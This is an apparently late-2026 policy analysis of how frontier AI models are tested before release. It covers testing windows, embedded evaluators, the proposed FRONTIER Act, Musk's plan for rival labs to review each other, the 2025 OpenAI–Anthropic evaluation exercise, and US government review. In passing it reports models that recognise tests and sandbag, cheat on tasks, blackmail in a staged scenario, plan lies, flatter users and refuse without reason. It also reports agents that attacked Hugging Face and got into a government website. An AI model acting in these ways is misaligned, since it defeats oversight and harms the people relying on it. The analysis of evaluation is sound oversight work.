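The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that giving testers at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the large-scale risks it covers and most testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, says this minimum is "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

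Only GPT-5 came close to the recommended time. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, but the testing took three weeks and it is unclear whether METR had access until the release. Apart from o3 and o4-mini, every other model in the table got half the recommended time or less.

However, the windows have not shrunk steadily. METR's were longer in the second half of 2025 than in 2024. The table covers only models for which someone disclosed a duration, so they may not be typical. METR's list includes evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but gives no windows for them.

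Meeting the 20-day standard need not delay a release by 20 days. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November. With 20 working days from the same start, METR would have finished around 2 December, 13 days after the actual release. OpenAI could have avoided that delay by handing over a checkpoint 13 days earlier, but METR would then have tested a less finished model.

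### What a short window leaves out

A week is enough to run existing automated tests, but a tester also needs time to set up the tools that bring out a model's best performance, read transcripts to see why the model failed, and rerun tests that went wrong. A threat simulation with novices in a laboratory would not fit most of the testing windows in the table. Tests of long tasks also take longer as models improve, because the tasks get longer and experts have more work to check.

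A contracted tester that needs more time can't make the lab delay a release. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a launch on 5 February. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than drawing a conclusion from a weak result, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's formal assessment.

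The tester may not see the final model either. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. If the lab changes the model's training or safeguards afterwards, the lab itself usually decides whether the old results still apply.

### Models that recognise a test

More time would not solve every problem. The International AI Safety Report found that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model might hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging, leading the lab to wrongly place it below a capability threshold. It might also follow the rules only because it suspects a test, and behave worse in real use.

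OpenAI says that some sandbagging or scheming may be visible only in a model's reasoning trace, so it gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's traces. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

This is useful evidence, but a trace may not include everything that influences an answer, and a model could recognise a test without writing that down. If a trace does mention a test, the tester still has to find out whether the model would have acted differently had it not suspected one. One way is to build a version of the test that looks like ordinary work and compare the results, but a tester with a one-week window does not have time to do this.

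Records of real use are harder to fake. An evaluator inside the lab could compare a model's test results with its behaviour in employees' daily work, if the lab allowed access to those records.

### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outsiders to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, according to Reuters. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what evaluators could see or how they would report.

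As recently as 5 October, both labs were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

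Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

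OpenAI's position improves on the contracts it published in 2025, which required written approval of the whole publication. Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is a large one, because the public has the least reason to assume that those evaluators are independent. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The labs do have a real problem, though, because information about a model's risks can also be valuable to a rival. For example, the details of a training method might explain both why a model learned to deceive its users and how the lab made it so capable. A reasonable compromise would let the lab remove such details but not the evaluator's conclusion, and have the evaluator mark each removal and state whether it matters. OpenAI's reply goes some way towards this.

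In one such arrangement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

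METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they drafted, edited and redacted. This is a bigger problem than the contract terms, because an evaluator with full control over the text can still soften it, knowing that the lab decides whether to invite anyone next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

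In September, evaluators published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and AI executives signed that month, includes independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how it should work.

Embedded evaluators should add few days to a release, because they can start long before there is a release candidate and don't have to relearn the lab's systems each time. They could also examine internal deployment and training, where the incidents of 2026 happened. But OpenAI's November agreements give its four assessors no say over the release, so a finding delays it only if the company decides to act.

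Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would also have drawbacks. An evaluator who has seen the inside of only one lab has nothing to compare it with, so they can't tell whether its containment is unusually weak. Each lab would also need its own team, and there may not be enough qualified people.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

An evaluator that fears losing its invitation would be in a stronger position if the law required the lab to hire an outside evaluator. This is the idea behind the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that would have had the head of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives this job to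 an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer is one that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Company | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them | Before or at each release of a new or substantially changed model |
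| Large developer | Hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows its own safety framework | Every year |
| Very large developer | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The audit alone would not catch weak rules, because a lab can follow them perfectly. The verifier also has to judge whether the rules, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A lab that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a considerable risk. Both the benefits and the risk are hard to estimate, and the lab has an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

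The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those involved in internal use. Its report would go to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. The lab would then have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab would have to publish a version of it. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but officials could ask to see the full text. This would partly ease the publication dispute, because a redaction would keep information from the public but not from the government.

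The lab would still choose and pay its verifier, and might prefer a lenient one. Licensing is supposed to counter this. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the lab failed to make. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

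Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could update their methods as models change, without waiting for Congress. But two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same lab, at least until the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments.

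### Why verification adds little delay

The bill's rules on audits and verifiers don't make a release wait for an outsider's approval, so the release latency is zero in ordinary cases. The only duty tied to each release is to publish a report, which the lab writes itself. In early 2026, each leading lab released a flagship model about every 55 days. At that pace, a lab could release three between six-monthly reports. The verifier would judge how the lab makes its decisions, and might never examine a particular model before its public release.

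The bill also has some faster procedures. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because the model has new capabilities, it must tell the lab and the government within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. A lab could still release the model during either process.

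Only an emergency order could force the developer to stop. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would allow most releases and stop a few for as long as the danger lasted. It would do little about models whose risks are worrying but not imminently catastrophic, the kind labs argue about most.

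Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, verifiers would not start soon. The government would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If officials took the full 180 days, the wait would be at least 18 months, during which a lab at the 2026 pace would release about ten flagship models.

There may also be too few verifiers. The bill orders a yearly study of whether they have enough capacity and independence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has introduced a bill that would instead have the government review each covered model before release.

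### The November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require labs to report on recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors largely without people) and undergo audits of it. Much of the self-improvement work would happen before any release, so these audits could detect risks that a pre-release test misses.

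The July bill would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The November revision would instead preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then keep or introduce stricter audit requirements than Congress sets.

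The bill may lose its Republican support over these changes. Obernolte had not agreed to them by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The original bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Ted Lieu, who is joining their House leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

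### State laws and Australia's plan

Until Congress acts, frontier labs' safety duties under American law come from the states, whose laws rely more on disclosure than on outside inspection. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this a critical first step because lawmakers need evidence about AI risks before they can write good rules. But it also concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

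SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Of the three, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper. As introduced in 2025, two other California bills would have gone further than SB 53. SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers, much as the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

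A disclosure law can still influence a release, because a lab that breaks its own published rules may be embarrassed or sued. But the law doesn't require a finished model to pass an outside check before release. Labs already write and publish the required documents as part of preparing for a launch, so the law should seldom change the release date.

Australia may go further, but its plan is still vague. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country. It did so on the same day that it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties. Companies would have to:

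- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies it would cover. It has also not settled what independent evaluation would involve or how to balance evaluators' access against trade secrets.

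The wording refers to evaluating models, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would mainly assess a company's practices. If Australia required an evaluation before each launch, labs might release models there later than elsewhere. If it only required companies to give evaluators access at some point, a lab could comply after the model was in use.

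## Rival labs test each other's models

The shortage of qualified evaluators would matter less if labs tested each other's models, because many people with the skills already work at rival labs. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, is the best-known advocate of this cross-lab review. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of it in 2025, but only on models that were already public.

### Musk's two proposals

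Musk described the idea in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted the leading labs to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give competitors a week or two of early access to each new model. According to Asianet Newsable, Chinese labs would take part, and reviewers would report risks to the US and Chinese governments. CNA quotes Musk as saying that if a company ignored a serious warning, "that would be the moment for government to step in and take action". He did not want officials to do the reviews, because he doubted that someone outside the field could tell whether a model was fit for release.

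At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies each run a test harness on the others' models, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. A test harness is software that runs a set of tests on a model and records the results.

Under Musk's proposal, each company would test its rivals' models with its own harness. He argued, in the abridged transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, that developers always miss something when they grade their own work, and that a mix of tests from different companies would catch more. He also wanted labs to make their harnesses open source. Reviewers would get access through an API and warn the public about faults the developer had not fixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente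 a OpenAI* (2026). He expected the risk of civil or criminal claims to push developers to act on such warnings.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Leading labs, including Chinese ones | Five American labs and three or four Chinese ones |
| Access | One or two weeks before release | Through an API before release |
| Tests | Not specified | Each reviewer's own harness |
| Who receives a warning | The US and Chinese governments | The public |
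| If the lab ignores it | Government steps in | The lab risks lawsuits or prosecution |

Neither version specifies how much access reviewers would get, such as whether they could test the model without its safeguards or read its reasoning trace. Musk also did not say how serious a fault must be to hold back a release, or who would decide when the developer and a rival disagree. It is unclear whether a reviewer would publish a fault that the developer had already fixed. Whether reviewers warn officials or the public also matters, because a public warning about an unfixed fault would alert attackers to it.

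Musk said in September that the competing labs had not accepted his proposal. He thought China probably would accept it, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made arrangements with embedded evaluators instead.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through public APIs, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models,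 not products like ChatGPT, which have extra protections.

Anthropic's main tool was an AI auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4. It started from 250 short instructions, made up a situation for each, and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. A second copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was under test.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make bombs and plan terrorist attacks, usually after only a direct request. o3 was much more resistant, and Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. But o3 also refused more often without good reason, clearly doing so in about 4% of conversations in these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3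 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a separate fictional scenario where a model could resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

OpenAI ran a wider mix of tests:

| Test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users try to trick the model into revealing a password in its hidden instructions | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
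| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
| Factual questions without web access | Questions about real people and other short factual questions | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused far less but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt a model to break rules or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models barely differed overall |

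Some of these results reflect the tests as much as the models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tool format in about 6% of conversations. The software didn't work with o3-pro at all, so Anthropic left that model out. In a test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to a setup that discarded the models' reasoning between turns.

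OpenAI's automatic grader also often marked a tactful refusal as a failure, and Claude models refused this way more often. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the difference in jailbreak results between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

Even an honest rival can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. OpenAI caught its grader's mistakes because staff had time to check the answers by hand. In a one-week review before a launch, they might have had to report the raw scores.

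The exercise gives only modest support to Musk's claim that rivals would be far more likely to find problems. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched what it was already working on, though it valued tests in areas it had explored less, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. But all these models were already in public use, which had given their developers time to learn about their faults. A rival testing a new model would probably find more problems that the developer didn't know about.

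The exercise can't show how long cross-lab review would delay a release, because no release was waiting on it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, after the testing but before the reports came out, and neither report covers it. The reports came out about seven weeks after testing ended, but reviewers checking a model before launch could give the developer their findings sooner, without first writing a polished report.

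The exercise also didn't lead quickly to routine testing before release. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, share information about threats but not unreleased models. xAI isn't a member. OpenAI had found the exercise's tests straightforward to run and thought standard software would make them easier, but Anthropic's researchers said close coordination took a lot of organising and expected it to remain a small part of their safety testing. They saw more promise in publishing their tests for anyone to use.

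### What rivals offer as reviewers

A leading lab already has testing software, computing power and people who know how frontier models go wrong. Much of the work is automated. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI investigator examined each model 50 times and took about half an hour each time, so testing one model would take about 25 hours even if the runs were done one after another. Reading the results is slower, but labs have experienced staff to do it.

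But the labs on Musk's list are not equally good at safety work. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall and OpenAI led on risk assessment, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that might be among the reviewers, also failed. The index grades how companies handle their own models, which isn't quite the same as skill in testing another lab's. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably learn most from each other's reviews, and each also has the most to gain if the other's release is delayed.

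That rivalry is also the argument for the scheme. As Musk put it, "competitors can keep each other honest". A contracted tester may soften its findings so that the lab invites it back, whereas a competitor benefits from finding a fault.

The labs could also start at once, without a new law or institution. Musk thought even six months would be too long to wait, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably take much longer to start work. But a voluntary arrangement can end just as quickly. A lab that expected a bad review could withdraw its model from testing, and under Musk's proposal nobody would have the authority to stop it.

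### Exaggeration and leniency

A rival lab has an incentive to find real faults in a model, but also to make small ones look serious. If its warning led to two weeks of bad headlines before a launch, the developer could lose customers even if the warning turned out to be wrong.

Companies in other industries have used safety reviews against competitors. The US Supreme Court ruled on one example in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive at a company that made boiler safety devices also held a senior post on the engineering society's committee for that part of its safety code. The executive helped arrange a letter from the society suggesting that a new competitor's device broke the code, and the company's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

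Labs could guard against this by agreeing on the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the model. A reviewer would then have to show which test the model failed and share the transcripts so that others could repeat the test. But a fixed harness loses part of the benefit of using rivals, who think of tests the developer didn't. Musk worries about models that learn to pass tests without becoming safer, and fixed tests in open-source harnesses would make this worse. Labs could instead publish the software and scoring rules but keep the questions secret until the review.

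The opposite danger is leniency. A lab that reports problems with a competitor's model can expect the same treatment at its own next launch, so two labs that review each other regularly might both learn to overlook borderline problems, even without an explicit agreement. Such an understanding is harder to sustain among eight or nine reviewers because any one of them could break it, but they all benefit from lenient standards if that means fewer delays.

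The 2025 reports show no obvious sign of either problem. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI corrected its own grader in Claude's favour. The labs exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. That was sensible, but in a review that could delay a launch, it would also let them bargain. No launch was at stake, so their good behaviour in 2025 is weak evidence of how they would act in 2026.

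A neutral referee could help with both problems. Reviewers would send it their transcripts and scores, and it would rerun disputed tests before anyone raised a public alarm. It could also compare the reviewers with each other. If seven labs tested for the same danger and only one reported it, the referee could check whether that lab had found something the others missed or was exaggerating. An outsider has already played a small part in the 2025 exercise. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to facilitate it.

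### Trade secrets and copying

Even with only API access, a competitor can see what a new model does well and train its own model on the answers (distillation).

Labs have reasons to distrust each other with access to their models. According to Awesome Agents Weekly's *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*, Musk said under oath that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August 2025, the month the two labs published their joint exercise, because OpenAI had allegedly used Claude in building new GPT models.

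Musk replies that the owner logs every query, so distillation would be easy to spot. He is partly right, because an owner could cap the number of answers and investigate anyone who asked for more. The cap could be set near the number behind the scores in Anthropic's main audit, which was roughly 26,000 (about 1,000 conversations with 16 answers each and 250 longer ones with about 40). But the logs can't show what the reviewer does with the answers, and a good test of whether a model can write difficult code also produces good training examples of difficult code. The labs would need a contract that limits how reviewers can use the answers and requires them to delete their copies.

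Labs face a harder choice over whether to share reasoning traces. OpenAI could read Claude Opus 4's reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on private reasoning text. Traces can be strong evidence. When o3 planned to lie, the plan was usually explicit in its trace. But traces also show a competitor how the model works through a problem, which is very useful for training another model to do the same.

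The reviewer could instead work on the owner's premises, or send its tests to run on the owner's computers, and take away only scores and approved excerpts. This protects the owner well, but it reveals the reviewer's tests to the owner, which could then train its models to pass them. The owner would also control the evidence, and OpenAI is unlikely to be more open with a competitor than it was with METR and Redwood.

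The risks are greatest for the tests Musk cares about most. He wants rivals to check whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, and testing this thoroughly requires a version with fewer safeguards. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, seven or eight competitors would have access to dangerous cyber capabilities before any customer did. Each would run the model as an agent in its own test environment, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a similar environment at OpenAI. More testers would mean more chances for another escape, including at labs with poor safety records.

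The US government would probably object to giving Chinese companies this kind of access. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts thought a sweeping AI deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping unlikely. A more realistic scheme might let foreign rivals test only the public version with its safeguards on, where they could still look for jailbreaks and deception. People with security clearances would run the most dangerous tests.

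### Days added and the load on reviewers

If a lab plans to launch ten days after it chooses a release candidate, a two-week review would delay the launch by four days, plus any time the lab needs for repairs. More reviewers need not lengthen the delay, because they can test at the same time.

The work grows with the number of labs. With eight or nine companies taking part, each would review the models of seven or eight others. If every lab released a flagship about every 55 days, as leading labs did in early 2026, each would receive a new rival model every seven or eight days. With two-week reviews, it would be testing about two at any time. The staff who can do these reviews also test the lab's own models, so a lab about to launch would be tempted to give its rivals' models less attention.

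If labs had been given two weeks to test each other's models before the November 2026 launches, Anthropic would have received Gemini 4 Carbon on 27 October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 3 November, while it was preparing to release Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This would have stretched its testers. Anthropic would also have learned roughly when both competitors planned to launch and how good their models were, and could have moved its own launch or changed its prices in response.

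### Antitrust limits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. An agreement between labs to test each other's models and report the results would probably fall into the second group.

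Cross-lab review could still cause legal trouble in two ways. Labs might exchange sensitive information, such as launch dates and capabilities. They might also promise to hold back a model until rivals are satisfied, which would let competitors decide when a lab may sell its product.

Labs couldn't rely on safety as a blanket defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. By the same logic, labs would struggle to defend a joint delay by saying that racing to release models is dangerous. They would have a better case if they could show that the tests made the models better and restricted competition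 no more than necessary.

The legally safest design is therefore for rivals only to report what they find and for each lab to decide independently whether to release its model. It is also the weakest check, because the developer can ignore the findings. Musk's July proposal partly avoids this trade-off by leaving the power to intervene with the government. An order from a public authority isn't an agreement between competitors, but the authority would need a law authorizing the order.

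Labs could reduce the remaining legal risk in several ways. They could use separate review teams who may not discuss a rival's model with colleagues in product development or sales. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act might cover joint safety testing, depending on how the labs set it up. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the authorities. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The letter would not bind authorities in Europe or China, which have their own competition laws.

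A neutral referee would also help here by sharing safety findings with the other labs while withholding launch dates and most capability results. Musk supports his proposal by citing the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system to prevent government intervention. But studios submit their films to a board of parents rather than rating each other's, so the system is closer to a jointly founded testing body than to review by rivals.

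## Government institutes test models before release

A government tester sells no competing model, needs no antitrust clearance, and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Musk wanted rival labs to do the testing instead because he doubted that officials could. In the United States, government testing has mainly fallen to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Labs submit models to both voluntarily, and neither can stop a release. The US government did take a frontier model off the market in June 2026, but it used a power unrelated to CAISI.

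### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI, originally the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

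CAISI can test models before and after their public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

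By November 2026, the administration had renamed the unit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the unit's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations and focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus suits dangers that testers can measure today better than the possibility that a model hides its abilities or escapes its developer's control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance.

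### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026, Trump postponed signing a draft order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, as CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

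The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under this framework, a lab can:

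- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access

Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and the period ends when staged access begins. The order doesn't oblige a lab to take part, wait for the results or act on them. It also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

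The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency | Develops the tests and framework with the two bodies below; its director decides which models are covered |
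| Treasury Department | Develops the tests and framework |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Develops the tests and framework; its director advises the NSA on which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and which models are covered |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the tests and framework |
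| CAISI, part of NIST | Leads unclassified evaluations under its own agreements; the order doesn't mention it |

The May draft did not include the Commerce Department, according to BGR. The order thus gives the main work to agencies other than the one that had spent almost two years arranging tests with the labs. One of them, CISA, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since he took office, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

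If a lab would normally give a model to its first partners ten days after settling on a release candidate, a 14-day review would delay their access by four days, a 30-day review by 20 days, and a 90-day review by 80 days. This assumes the agencies take the full time and find nothing to fix. Leading labs released a flagship about every 55 days in early 2026, so under the May draft, though not under the signed order, a lab could have had its next flagship ready before the previous one finished review.

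### A framework nobody has published

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

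Semafor reported in August that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and was asking labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If so, the order's maximum may have become the usual period. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top American models and exempt cheaper ones.

Large labs benefit from knowing rules that their smaller competitors can't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the administration to publish the framework. A small developer needs to know whether its model might be covered before it spends months building a product that could face a 30-day wait.

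Semafor's columnist attributes the secrecy to the government mainly wanting a head start on what is coming. This could help with both cyber offence and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. If that is the main purpose, the review is for the government's own benefit, and the public shouldn't read it as a judgement that the model is safe. The columnist sees little prospect of anyone certifying a model as "safe".

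The government, like the labs, has good reason to keep its test questions secret. But officials could publish the rest of the framework, including which kinds of model it covers, how long testing takes and what happens after a bad result, without revealing those questions.

### What the labs and the public receive

CAISI gives labs findings that they can use to improve their products, but the order requires agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Budd (2026) takes this to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate. On that reading, a lab could give the government its best model for 30 days and not learn what the testers found.

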